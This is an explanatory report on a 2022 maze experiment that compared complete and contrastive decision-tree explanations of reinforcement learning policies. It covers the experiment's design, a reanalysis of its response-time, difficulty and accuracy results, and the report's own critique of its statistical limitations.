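# Complete versus contrastive explanations of reinforcement learning policies: what experiments with people have found about response time and comprehension

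## Complete and contrastive explanations of a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives its action in each state it can meet. People who work beside the agent, or who must decide whether to deploy it, need some explanation of its policy. A complete explanation gives the agent's action in every state, while a contrastive explanation gives only the differences from a policy the reader already knows. This report covers which of the two people use faster, find easier and understand better.

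Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested both forms with people in a maze experiment, reported in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* Whenever the complete explanation was no longer than the contrastive one, participants did better with it on speed or perceived difficulty. When the contrastive explanation was much shorter, neither form had a significant advantage.

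### States, policies and decision trees

A state is the part of the agent's situation that the policy takes into account. On a map, it may be just the agent's horizontal and vertical position. An action is a move the agent can make in that state, such as one square up or right. Researchers write the policy as π, and π(S) is the action the agent takes in state S. The maze experiment used deterministic policies, under which the agent always takes the same action in the same state. Saulières, in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), distinguishes these from stochastic policies, which give each action a probability. Two stochastic policies can agree to varying degrees in a single state, so the definitions below would need some changes to cover them.

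Many current policies are neural networks, and nobody can read a rule off a network's weights. A decision tree, which is made of true-or-false tests, can stand in for the network. To find the action for a given state, the reader starts at the top, answers each test, and follows the matching branch until reaching a leaf, which names the action. Two numbers describe a tree's size: its depth (the most tests on any path) and its number of leaves. Trees are the most common form of readable policy in Saulières's review of more than 250 papers. Ten of those papers learn a tree directly, and seventeen train one to imitate a policy that is hard to read.

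A decision tree that explains a policy can itself be hard to understand if it is large. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey, describes a tree that imitates an agent in a Mario game. Deeper versions of the tree earned more reward, but their decision paths were longer and harder to understand. It would therefore be useful to shorten a tree without making it wrong, and contrastive explanation seemed like a possible way to do so.

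A tree for the whole policy is a global explanation, because it covers every state. A local explanation covers one decision. For example, a picture might highlight the part of a video game screen that led to a single move. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys of the field and counted 192 papers on whole policies and 105 on single actions. However, most existing contrastive methods were local when Narayanan and colleagues ran their experiment. These methods compared one action with another in a given state, or compared the consequences of each.

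### The two definitions

Narayanan and colleagues define a complete explanation as a human-readable function that returns the agent's action for every state:

$$e_{\text{complete}}(S) = \pi(S)$$

A contrastive explanation needs a second ingredient, the contrast policy, which is another mapping from states to actions and one the reader already knows:

$$e_{\text{contrastive}}(S, \pi_{\text{contrast}}) = \begin{cases} \pi(S) & \text{if } \pi(S) \neq \pi_{\text{contrast}}(S) \\ \text{"same as contrast"} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

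A contrastive explanation gives the agent's action only where it differs from the contrast policy's action. Elsewhere, the reader sees only the note "same as contrast" and has to work out the action from the contrast policy. That policy need not belong to a trained agent. In one of the paper's examples, it is what the user would have done without an agent.

For a map of 400 squares, a list of every square and its action would satisfy the first formula except for the requirement that it be "human-readable", and hardly anyone would call it an explanation. Both functions therefore take the form of decision trees. Every leaf of a complete tree names an action, while some leaves of a contrastive tree may instead refer the reader to the contrast policy.

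The two trees give the same information about the agent only to a reader who has access to the contrast policy. Other readers can't tell what the agent does where the contrastive tree is labelled "same as contrast". For a reader who has the contrast policy, the contrastive tree also marks where the two policies differ, which a reader of the complete tree would have to find by comparison. This is useful to someone who wants to know what has changed since the last version of an agent, but someone who has to predict what the agent will do next can manage without it.

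### Two agents on a grid

This example uses a 20 by 20 grid, with x and y running from 0 to 19, and leaves out rules for obstacles and edges. The contrast policy is to go up when y is below 10 and down otherwise. Participants in the maze experiment learned this policy plus a rule for blocked squares. Agent A follows the contrast policy except that it goes right when x is above 15. Agent B always goes up.

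| | Complete explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | If x > 15, right. Otherwise, if y < 10, up; if not, down. | If x > 15, right. Otherwise, same as contrast. |
| Agent B | Up. | If y < 10, same as contrast. Otherwise, up. |

For agent A, the complete tree has three leaves and the contrastive tree has two, so the contrastive explanation is shorter. But it doesn't reduce the number of tests for a reader at x = 5, y = 4. With the complete tree, the reader checks whether x is above 15, then whether y is below 10, and answers "up". With the contrastive tree, the reader makes the first check, reaches "same as contrast", and must recall the contrast policy from memory to make the second. The same is true for 320 of the 400 squares. In the other 80, where x is above 15, one test is enough with either tree.

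For agent B, the complete tree is instead the smaller one. It is a single leaf with no test, while the contrastive tree has two leaves, even though the agent and the contrast policy agree on half the grid. The contrastive tree has to include the dividing line at y = 10, which comes from the contrast policy and has nothing to do with how B behaves. So a large overlap between two policies does not guarantee a short contrastive tree. Whether the contrastive tree is shorter than the complete one depends on whether the border between agreement and disagreement is simpler than the policy itself.

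Agent A's case generalises. Suppose the contrast policy needs a tree of k leaves, and the agent departs from it in one region that a single test can identify. Putting that test on top of the contrast policy's tree gives a complete tree of k + 1 leaves, while the contrastive tree has two, however large k is. The contrastive tree can be much smaller, but a reader outside the region still has to make that one test and then all the tests the contrast policy requires, unless they know the contrast policy well enough to recall its answer without working through it. How often people know a policy that well is an empirical question and can't be derived from the formulas.

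### Why researchers expected contrast to help

The case for contrastive explanations comes from the philosophy of explanation. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton observes that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that", and that the right answer changes with the "that". A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why the famine struck India rather than other countries with the same drought. To explain that, one might cite the government's failure to store food. On Lipton's account, a good answer names a cause that is present on one side of the comparison and has no counterpart on the other, and the question holds fixed whatever the two sides share.

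One of his examples resembles the problem of a person with a misbehaving agent. A car is belching black smoke. A full explanation, from which the smoke can be deduced, would include many causes that also keep the car running, and removing one of those might only stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to lead the owner to the fault. Rachum and colleagues make a similar complaint about explanations of whole policies. If a warehouse robot stacks boxes well but drives at people too fast, an explanation that also covers the stacking is mostly irrelevant to someone worried about the driving.

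Miller (2017) brought this line of thought to computer science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 250 publications from the social sciences. He concluded that when people ask why an event P happened, they are asking why P happened rather than some Q, even if they don't mention Q. In the terms he takes from Lipton, P is the fact and Q is the foil. A contrast policy is a foil that consists of a whole policy. Miller argues that complete explanations place too great a cognitive burden on people, and that contrastive explanations are also easier to produce because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases. For example, if a program labels a picture "beetle" and the user asks why it did not choose "spider", the explanation can cite the six legs and leave out the eyes, wings and stingers.

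Miller also considers the objection that an AI model is more abstract than real events, so its complete explanation may be short enough for anyone to follow. This objection has some force for small decision trees. He replies that length is only part of the matter, since people "seem to be cognitively wired to process contrastive explanations" and a layperson will probably find them more intuitive anyway. This claim is bolder than the one about brevity, because it implies that a contrastive explanation should help more than a complete one of the same length. The maze experiment did not support it.

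Both arguments depend on how similar the fact and the foil are. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), in a passage that Miller quotes, Lipton says a sensible contrastive question requires that "the fact and the foil have a largely similar history". When the histories have little in common, there are too many differences for any to stand out, and the person answering does not know where to begin. For policies, the equivalent is overlap between what the agent does and what the reader expects. Narayanan and colleagues expect a contrastive explanation to cut redundancy when this overlap is large, though Agent B shows that even a fair amount may not be enough. Miller also reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber doubt the premise that every why-question has a hidden foil. They hold that people often ask plain "why" questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and reserve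 contrastive questions for events that surprise them.

The formulas change the theory somewhat. For Lipton and Miller, a complete explanation lists all the causes of an event, and a contrastive one picks out the cause that made the difference. The two functions above return actions, so they describe what the agent does. The closest thing to a cause in them is the test on the path to a leaf ("x is above 15"). The argument about leaving out shared material still applies fairly well. It is less clear that the psychological argument does, because its evidence is about how people ask and answer questions about why single events happened, and predicting an agent's next move from a tree is a different activity.

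In conversation, the person who asks has a foil in mind, and the listener has to guess it. When the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he answered that the money was there. His answer would have suited someone who wondered why he did not rob other places. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied such guesses with 200 participants and 15 short stories. One group chose the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. Their choices correlated most strongly with another group's judgments of what could have happened instead (r = 0.82), and less with judgments of which alternative was closest to the actual event (0.62) or of what would happen next (0.58). A contrastive explanation that names the contrast policy spares the reader this guesswork, but the reader may have to work with a foil that someone else picked.

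### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Writers on reinforcement learning often use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" almost interchangeably, although the two kinds of explanation answer different questions. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard definition of a counterfactual explanation, which describes how input x would have to change for a model that made decision y to decide otherwise. For example, a bank customer whose loan application fails might learn that a higher income would have changed the outcome. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) apply this idea to agents in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*. To explain why an agent took an action in some state, their software searches for a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. They also say counterfactuals have a "contrastive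 nature", an example of how the two terms get mixed.

Miller distinguishes counterfactual from contrastive explanations by what the alternative replaces, which is a cause in a counterfactual explanation and an outcome in a contrastive one. On the grid, agent A stands at x = 17, y = 4 and goes right. A counterfactual explanation is that A, following the same policy, would have gone up if it had stood two squares to the left, at x = 15. A contrastive explanation is that A goes right from its actual position, whereas the contrast policy would take it up.

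### Prediction, speed and difficulty

To test whether an explanation works, experimenters have people use it in a task. In action prediction, the participant looks at the explanation and a particular state and predicts what the agent will do there. The share of correct answers measures comprehension. Response time runs from the display of the question to the participant's answer. Perceived difficulty is the participant's own rating of how hard the question was, which in the maze experiment ranged from 1 ("very easy") to 5 ("very hard"). All three measure understanding only indirectly, and an explanation that does better on one may do worse on another.

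## The 2022 maze experiment: design

Narayanan and colleagues presented the maze experiment as a poster at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2022. They wanted to know whether either form of explanation lets people work faster when both are the same size, and whether the smaller one always does better when the sizes differ. To test this, they needed policies for which they could choose the size of both the complete and the contrastive tree, and a contrast policy that every participant knew.

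### The maze and Alice's policy

The maze is the 20 by 20 grid from the earlier example with some squares blocked, and the state is again the agent's position, x and y. The agent's five actions are to move one square up, down, left or right, or to stay put. The agent cannot enter a blocked square or leave the grid.

Participants saw the policies presented as two players in a game. Bob is the agent whose moves they had to predict, and Alice is the contrast policy. As in the earlier example, Alice moves up when y is below 10 and down otherwise, but she stays put if that move is blocked.

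Participants had to memorise Alice's policy at the start of the contrastive questions. They saw it in words and as a picture, then answered five practice questions about it, repeating the instructions and questions until they got them right. Halfway through the contrastive questions, they answered another question about Alice as a memory check. Of the 51 people in the final sample, 50 (98.04%) answered it correctly.

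So the participants knew the contrast policy, but they had learned it only minutes earlier, and nothing had led them to expect that Bob would behave like Alice. In theory, contrastive explanation is attractive when the foil is something the person already expected. For example, a doctor who compares a treatment agent with her own habits doesn't need to work through a rule to say what she would have done, and she may be surprised when the agent does something else. The maze experiment could not test whether such a foil helps more.

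### From random rules to decision trees

No agent learned anything in this experiment. Narayanan and colleagues generated Bob's policies at random from a template with three conditions and four actions:

- If condition 1 holds, check condition 2. If it holds, take action a₁; otherwise take a₂.
- If condition 1 fails, check condition 3. If it holds, take action a₃; otherwise take a₄.

Each condition joins two thresholds with "and" or "or", and each threshold is an upper or lower bound on x or y. One possible condition is "x < 5 or x > 14". The thresholds and the four actions are random.

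For each candidate policy, the researchers drew 10,000 random states and labelled every state twice, once for the complete explanation and once for the contrastive one. A standard tree-learning program then built one tree from each set of labels, using nine tenths of the states and no limit on depth or number of leaves. Besides x and y, the program could use four yes-or-no features that record whether the next square up, down, left or right is blocked. A policy stayed in the pool only if each of its trees correctly labelled at least 99% of the remaining states.

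Because of this threshold, participants read a nearly exact description of Bob, so errors in the tree could hardly explain errors in their answers. The threshold was probably easy to meet, because the maze has only 400 squares and 9,000 training states cover practically all of them, more than 20 times each on average. A tree of unlimited size can reproduce almost any fixed rule on a map that small. It was harder to meet the threshold while also keeping both trees the right size.

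Random rules on a grid avoid two problems that arise with policies learned by real agents. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) asked 50 people to predict actions from a decision tree that imitates a neural network trained to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They pruned the displayed trees to depth three to make them readable, but the performance they report is that of the full trees. The trees also test numbered features that a network extracts from the screen (for instance, whether feature 13 is at most 0.81), which have no everyday meaning.

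A drawback of this design is that Bob has no goal. A trained agent's moves usually serve one, and a person who has worked it out can often guess the next move without consulting an explanation. Participants had only the tree to help them predict Bob's moves. The maze therefore isolates how well people read trees, but it provides weaker evidence about how they come to understand a trained agent.

A random rule also need not resemble Alice's, whereas a new version of an agent may behave mostly like the old one. Narayanan and colleagues selected policies by tree size and do not report how many squares Bob and Alice agree on.

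### Four combinations of size

A small tree in this experiment has a depth of 3 and either 4 or 5 leaves. A large tree has a depth of 5 and either 9 or 10 leaves. Fixing the depth controls how many tests a reader may have to make, and fixing the number of leaves controls how much is on the screen.

Every policy has a complete tree and a contrastive tree, and each can be small or large, which gives four conditions. Narayanan and colleagues chose two policies for each condition, eight in all. They crossed the sizes because policies with small contrastive trees may differ systematically from policies with small complete trees. Within each condition, both types of tree describe the same two policies, so different results for the two types can't come from differences between policies.

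However, two policies per condition is a small sample. If one of the policies in the condition with two large trees has confusing thresholds, people will respond to it slowly, and it will be impossible to tell from the data whether the thresholds or the size of the trees slowed them down. Recruiting more participants would not help, because they would all see the same policies. The problem is worst for comparisons between conditions, such as small complete trees against large ones, because those trees always describe different policies. Even within a condition, a clear difference between the forms is based on only two policies and might not hold for others with trees of the same size.

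### One question in both forms

For each question, the maze appeared on the left of the screen and the tree on the right. A red circle marked Bob's position in the maze, with the coordinates written above. Leaves that named an action were blue, and leaves that read "same as Alice" were green. Participants then picked one of the five actions.

In an invented policy that fits the template, Bob goes right when x is above 14 and left when x is below 5. In the columns between, he goes up when y is below 7 and right otherwise. In this example, no obstacle lies directly above any square where he goes up. Alice also goes up on those squares, but she differs from Bob everywhere else. Bob's complete and contrastive trees then both have depth 3 and four leaves. They differ only in one leaf, which is "up" in the complete tree and "same as Alice" in the contrastive tree.

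Now put Bob at x = 8, y = 4.

| Check | With the complete tree | With the contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is x > 14? No. | Is x > 14? No. |
| 2 | Is x < 5? No. | Is x < 5? No. |
| 3 | Is y < 7? Yes. Answer: up. | Is y < 7? Yes. Leaf: same as Alice. |
| 4 | | Is y < 10? Yes, so Alice would go up. |
| 5 | | Is the square above blocked? No. Answer: up. |

The complete tree takes three checks and the contrastive tree takes five, although the two are the same size. The contrastive tree's last two checks also depend on a rule that participants had to remember, and the fifth requires looking at the map again. A quick reader could skip the fourth check here, having just seen that y is below 7. The contrastive tree requires no extra work where it gives an action.

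Narayanan and colleagues chose test squares whose path to the answer was within one test of the tree's full depth, so that the number of checks would stay close to the size of the tree. This meant two or three tests for a small tree and four or five for a large one. They used the same square for both forms of a policy. In each condition, one of the two contrastive questions ended at "same as Alice" and the other at a named action, so participants could not learn to favour one kind of answer. Adding two checks for each "same as Alice" leaf gives the following totals.

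| Sizes of the two trees | Complete | Contrastive, ending at an action | Contrastive, ending at "same as Alice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 2–3 | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 4–5 | 2–3 | 4–5 |
| Both large | 4–5 | 4–5 | 6–7 |

The contrastive explanation should do best in the third row, where its tree has about half as many leaves, but for one of the two policies in that condition it saves no checks. In each row with trees of equal size, one contrastive question requires two more checks than the complete version. The comparison is still fair for deciding which explanation to give people, because using a contrastive explanation involves consulting the contrast policy. It is a less fair test of whether people find contrasts more natural to think with, because the extra checks could hide that advantage.

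Counting checks is a reasonable way to estimate effort. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) had 69 people classify animals with decision trees and varied the depth of the leaf that held the answer. Answers took significantly longer when the leaf was deeper in 13 of 18 comparisons, and leaf depth affected answer times more than the number of leaves did. But counting gives every check equal weight, and recalling part of Alice's rule may well take longer than reading a test off the screen, so a count of two extra checks may understate the extra effort.

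Some further requirements kept the questions unambiguous. The test square was never blocked, never on the border of the grid, and always at least one square away from the line where Alice changes direction, so that nobody had to remember whether she goes up or down at exactly 10. The appendix gives this line as x = 10, but Alice's rule depends on y, so this is probably a slip in the write-up. If the researchers did apply the requirement to x, some test squares could have been on the line they meant to avoid.

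### Two blocks of four questions

Each participant answered eight questions in two blocks, one with complete explanations and one with contrastive explanations. Each block had one question from each size condition, and no participant saw the same policy twice. Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second. After each answer, the timer stopped, participants rated the question's difficulty, and then they learned whether they were right.

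Putting accuracy first makes the response times easier to interpret, because a fast answer is less likely to be a careless guess. It also limits how much the two forms can differ in accuracy, so Narayanan and colleagues made response time their primary measure. They subtracted each participant's average response time from that person's individual times, so a response counts as fast or slow only relative to that person's own average.

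This is a within-subject design, in which every participant used both forms. It removes differences between people from the comparison, because a slow reader is slow with both trees. With so few participants, that makes a real difference between the forms more likely to show. Differences between questions could still affect the comparison. No policy appeared twice, so a participant who saw one of a condition's two policies with a complete tree saw the other with a contrastive tree, and one of those policies might be easier. That difference would cancel out on average if half the participants had the reverse arrangement, but the write-up does not describe how the researchers assigned policies to blocks.

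A more serious gap is that Narayanan and colleagues do not report which block came first or whether the order varied. People usually get faster with practice, and these participants also received feedback after every question. If everyone had the same form of explanation second, whether complete or contrastive, practice alone could have made that form look faster. The usual remedy for such an order effect is to give half the participants each order.

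Piltaver and colleagues noticed a learning effect when they piloted their survey. They then arranged the questions within each task in a Latin square, so that each question appeared equally often at each position.

### Recruitment and exclusions

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. An early round of 27 responses included an extra question asking participants to describe Bob's strategy in one or two sentences. That round paid $7 and was open to workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. The researchers then dropped the question because it was unclear even to people who otherwise did well. They also lowered the requirements to about 500 approved tasks and a 90% approval rate, and reduced the pay to $5.

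Before the main questions, participants practised on a sample policy and had to predict three moves correctly. Anyone who made a mistake got a second try with a new policy. The researchers excluded the 36 of 87 people (41%) who needed more than two tries. The remaining 51 supplied 204 pairs of responses, each with one response to a complete question and one to a contrastive question from the same size condition. The researchers removed another 8 pairs because one of the responses took more than two minutes, probably because the participant was distracted. Raising or removing this limit did not change the statistical results.

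The final sample therefore consists of people who could read a decision tree after brief instruction. Narayanan and colleagues accept that their results may not hold for the general population. They add that people who use such explanations in practice, particularly where the risks are high, would probably receive more training than an online experiment allows.

The exclusions may also have affected the comparison. The experiment excluded anyone who failed "either of the sets" of practice questions, which suggests one set for each form of explanation. If so, it left out people who could follow complete trees but not contrastive ones, and its results would understate how hard the contrastive form is for people in general. It would also have left out people with the opposite difficulty, but they are probably rarer, since reading a contrastive tree requires the same skill in following branches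 and then a second step.

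## The 2022 maze experiment: results

Participants never did significantly better with the contrastive explanation. When both trees were small, they found the complete one easier, and when both were large, they answered faster with it. When only the complete tree was small, they answered faster with it and found it easier. When only the contrastive tree was small, no measure differed significantly. The response time differences in the table are complete minus contrastive, so a negative t means people were faster with the complete tree.

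| Sizes of the two trees | Pairs* | Response time | Effect size* | Perceived difficulty | Accuracy, complete and contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 51 | t = −1.99, p = 0.052 | −0.28 | Complete easier, p = 0.002 | 86%, 80% |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 46 | t = −3.03, p = 0.004 | −0.45 | Complete easier, p = 0.011 | 83%, 72% |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 50 | t = 0.41, p = 0.68 | 0.06 | No significant difference, p = 0.23 | 84%, 92% |
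| Both large | 50 | t = −4.33, p = 0.00007 | −0.61 | No significant difference, p = 0.11 | 90%, 80% |

Each t is the average difference in response time divided by its standard error. Each p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two forms really took the same time. The columns with an asterisk are new calculations that are not in the paper. The numbers of pairs follow from the accuracy figures (0.8627, for example, is 44 out of 51). They add up to 197, although 196 pairs should have remained after the exclusions, and Narayanan and colleagues do not explain the extra one.

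For a paired comparison, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives an effect size equal to t divided by the square root of the number of pairs. This is the average difference, measured in standard deviations of the differences. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Lakens warns that these values are arbitrary. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.61 means that about 73% of people are faster with the complete tree, and −0.28 means about 61%. Experiments that show each form to a separate group divide by the spread between people instead, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable with these.

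### Response time

The clearest difference in speed came when both trees were large. The paper's main text gives the p-value for this difference as 0.0074 and the appendix gives 0.000074, both of which are significant. The appendix must be right, because a t of −4.33 from 50 pairs corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00007. The appendix also ranks this p-value as the third smallest of all the tests, and 0.0074 would be the fifth smallest.

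With two small trees, the complete one was again faster on average, but the p-value of 0.052 was just above the usual threshold of 0.05 and about twice the corrected threshold of 0.025. Narayanan and colleagues corrected the thresholds because they ran 16 tests, which at a threshold of 0.05 would produce nearly one false positive on average even if nothing differed. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets stricter thresholds for the smaller ones. Six of the 16 results were significant after the correction.

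In one place the appendix calls this a Bonferroni correction, a stricter method that would require every p-value to be below about 0.003. The speed difference when both trees were large would still be significant. Neither result from the condition with a small complete tree and a large contrastive tree would be, so the evidence from that condition is somewhat weaker.

The researchers subtracted each participant's average time before testing, but this does not affect the results of these four comparisons. For example, if someone averages 22 seconds and takes 20 with the complete tree and 26 with the contrastive one, the adjusted times are −2 and 4, which still differ by 6 seconds. Analysing the logarithms of the times might have changed the results. People who are slow overall tend to have larger differences in seconds, so they count for more in the average, and using logarithms would have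 reduced their influence.

The paper shows the differences in seconds only as a box plot and gives no averages, so even where the complete tree's advantage is clearly real, it is hard to tell whether it would matter to someone at work.

### When only the contrastive tree was small

This condition matters most for the argument that contrastive explanations help by being shorter. The contrastive tree had about half as many leaves as the complete one, but people were no faster with it. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the two "take similar amounts of time to process".

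A p-value of 0.68 isn't enough to show that. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a result can be non-significant because there is no meaningful difference, or because the sample was too small or too variable to reveal one. They recommend setting a range of differences too small to matter, then checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it.

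Here the effect size of 0.06 has a 90% confidence interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.29 and a 95% interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.34, both also new calculations. If differences below 0.2 are too small to matter, the experiment has not shown that the two trees are equally fast, because the 90% interval extends past 0.2 on the side that favours the contrastive tree. Both intervals exclude a difference of half a standard deviation in either direction.

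The short contrastive tree may therefore still have a modest advantage, perhaps even as large as the 0.28 advantage that the complete tree had when both were small. With 50 people, a test would detect a true effect of that size only about half the time. So "no worse", the abstract's phrase for complete explanations that are larger than contrastive ones, is a little too strong. It would be safer to say that halving the number of leaves did not make the contrastive tree much faster to use.

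### Difficulty ratings and preferences

Participants rated the complete tree as easier in both conditions where it was small, whatever the size of the contrastive tree. The researchers compared the ratings with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the two ratings by size and checks whether the larger differences mostly favour the same tree. The standard form of the test excludes participants who gave both trees the same rating.

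The paper does not report how many people that was, but the number can be reconstructed from the test statistics. With two small trees, 34 of the 51 participants apparently gave both questions the same difficulty rating, and at least 15 of the other 17 apparently found the contrastive tree harder. With a small complete tree and a large contrastive one, 22 of 46 seem to have given equal ratings, as do 28 of 50 in each of the other two conditions.

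With two small trees, the difference was clear in the ratings but uncertain in the times, while with two large trees it was clear in the times but uncertain in the ratings. This may just be noise, since both measures leaned towards the complete tree in both conditions. The five-point scale is also coarse, so a person who finds two large trees "hard" has little room to rate one as harder.

At the end of the experiment, participants compared the two forms directly. The appendix lists an "explanation preference" test with a chi-square statistic of 18.84 and p = 0.000014, but not which form participants preferred. A split of 41 to 10 among 51 people would give exactly this statistic. The majority probably preferred the complete form, since the caption describes the significant results as "generally suggesting that complete explanations are less cognitively demanding". If so, this is among the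 strongest results in the paper, and it is odd that the main text leaves it out.

### Accuracy

Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five actions. Narayanan and colleagues found no significant differences between complete and contrastive explanations.

These tests had little chance of finding a difference. They used McNemar's test, which counts only people who got exactly one of the two questions right. That left between 8 and 11 people per condition. The accuracy figures and test statistics give the following counts.

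| Sizes of the two trees | Right only with complete | Right only with contrastive | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 7 | 4 | 0.55 |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 2 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Both large | 8 | 3 | 0.23 |

The researchers also used the exact version of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) advises against this version because it produces needlessly large p-values. The mid-p version it recommends would not have changed the conclusion here, because the smallest p-value it gives is about 0.11.

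The counts nevertheless follow the same pattern as the times. In the three conditions where the complete tree was no larger than the contrastive one, 22 of the 31 people who got exactly one question right got it with the complete tree. A sign test on those 31 gives p = 0.03. This is weak evidence, because the same person can appear in more than one condition and the three conditions were pooled only after the results were known. But it counts against the idea that participants were slower with contrastive trees because they were being more careful and getting more answers right.

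The results leaned toward contrastive explanations only in the condition where the contrastive tree was smaller. The short contrastive trees in that condition had the highest accuracy in the experiment (92%). If a larger experiment confirmed this, it would be the best evidence so far that a shorter contrastive explanation can help.

### How much a larger tree slowed people down

The appendix also reports a t-test of the effect of tree size for each form. It doesn't name the measure, but this is almost certainly response time, since the paper uses t-tests only for that. Larger contrastive trees were associated with slower answers (t = −4.75, p = 0.000004). The difference was smaller for complete trees (t = −1.99, p = 0.048) and was not significant after the correction, which set the threshold at 0.022.

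The paper does not test whether the effect of size differs between contrastive and complete explanations. The effect was significant for contrastive explanations and not for complete ones, but this does not show that the two effects differ, which would require testing the difference itself. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes inferring a difference from such results as a common error.

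A rough calculation from the published figures puts the slowdown as trees grow at about 0.68 standard deviations for contrastive trees and 0.28 for complete ones. The difference of 0.39 is a little under twice its standard error (p of about 0.05), if the two estimates are independent. So growth may well slow people down more with contrastive trees, but the evidence is borderline.

The same problem affects the paper's statement that the advantage of complete trees is "more exaggerated as explanation sizes grow". The statement rests on the difference between −0.28 with two small trees and −0.61 with two large ones, for which a similar rough calculation gives p = 0.11.

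There are two other reasons to be cautious about the size tests. First, the degrees of freedom implied by their statistics show that they treated all 197 answers of each form as independent, although each participant supplied up to four of them. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that counting answers instead of people can make results look more certain than they are. The result for contrastive trees is probably strong enough to withstand this, but the result for complete trees was already marginal. Second, the small and large trees described different policies, four of each.

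### Why contrastive explanations did worse

Narayanan and colleagues say their results do not show why the contrastive form did worse. They suggest the cause may be the "additional cognitive load of keeping the contrast policy in mind" or some factor they did not explore.

The load could come from having to recall and apply Alice's rule on reaching a "same as Alice" leaf, which would add time only to those questions. It could also come from having to keep Alice's rule in memory throughout the contrastive block, which could slow down every question, including those where the tree names the action.

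A test in the appendix called "contrast reference impact" seems to bear on this. It found no significant difference (t = 0.52, p = 0.60), and the paper gives no other details. The t and p values are consistent with a comparison of two groups totaling 197 answers, the number for a single form. The test most likely compares contrastive questions that ended at "same as Alice" with those that ended at a named action.

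If that reading is correct, the result is surprising, because questions that ended at "same as Alice" required about two extra checks and should have taken longer. The result suggests that participants could apply Alice's rule quickly once they had memorised it, perhaps because they could answer "up" or "down" from a glance at the map. But the test could easily have missed a real slowdown, since the 95% confidence interval allows one of about a third of a standard deviation. Each policy also had only one test square, so the comparison is again between one set of four policies and another.

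A delay only at the last step would also fail to explain why large contrastive trees did so badly. Looking up Alice's move takes two checks whatever the tree's size, so it should add the same number of seconds for small and large trees. If the gap between the two forms really widens with size, something must be slowing people down earlier, while they work through the tree. Keeping a second rule in memory could slow them at that stage.

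The tests in the trees could also have affected the results. Bob's random rules depend only on x and y, so a complete tree needs no other tests. Alice's move also depends on whether the next square is blocked, so a contrastive tree may need tests about blocked squares to mark where Bob and Alice agree. For each of these tests, the reader has to look away from the tree to the maze, so two trees with the same depth and number of leaves could require different amounts of work. Narayanan and colleagues do not report how often such tests occurred, though anyone with the eight pairs of trees could count them.

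Another possibility is that Alice was the wrong foil, since participants had no reason to expect Bob to behave like her. An experiment on a different task gives this idea some support. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 628 people made exercise recommendations, most of them with help from an AI. Some saw an explanation that justified only the AI's choice, while others saw one that compared it with the choice a separate model of human answers predicted a person would make.

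People who saw the comparison with a likely human choice improved more at making the decisions themselves, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. People learned less when the foil was random than when it was the predicted human choice, but this difference was only marginally significant. This experiment measured how well people learned to make a decision, which differs from predicting an agent's move with a tree on the screen. Still, Doshi-Velez worked on both experiments, and the contrast did better in the one where it addressed a mistake people were likely to make.

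Practice may explain part of the gap between the forms, since the order of the two blocks is unknown. But an order effect would shift every condition in the same direction, so it could not by itself explain why the complete tree's advantage disappeared when only the contrastive tree was small.

### Would contrast win with much larger trees?

Narayanan and colleagues kept the trees small enough to fit on a screen and be reasonably easy to use. They expect much larger complete trees to be "really difficult for participants to understand", which would make contrastive explanations compare more favourably.

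This is plausible, but the paper's size tests suggest that the shift may not happen until trees are quite large. When the tree was complete, people were only slightly slower with 9 or 10 leaves than with 4 or 5. The number of steps needed to follow one path depends on the tree's depth, and a tree can have many more leaves without being much deeper.

The maze experiment also limited how much larger a complete tree needed to be than an equivalent contrastive one. Replacing every "same as Alice" leaf with a small tree for Alice's rule turns a contrastive tree into a complete one. That small tree has two levels of tests (is y below 10, and is the next square blocked?) and four leaves. A contrastive tree of depth 3 with five leaves, at least one of which names an action, therefore has a complete equivalent of depth 5 or less with at most 17 leaves. The large complete trees in the experiment already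 had depth 5.

Researchers would need a more complicated contrast policy than Alice's to make the complete tree much deeper while keeping the contrastive tree small. Participants would have to know that policy, and they could hardly memorise one with dozens of branches in a few minutes. The natural test would use people who already know a complicated policy from experience, such as operators who have worked with an earlier version of an agent for months.

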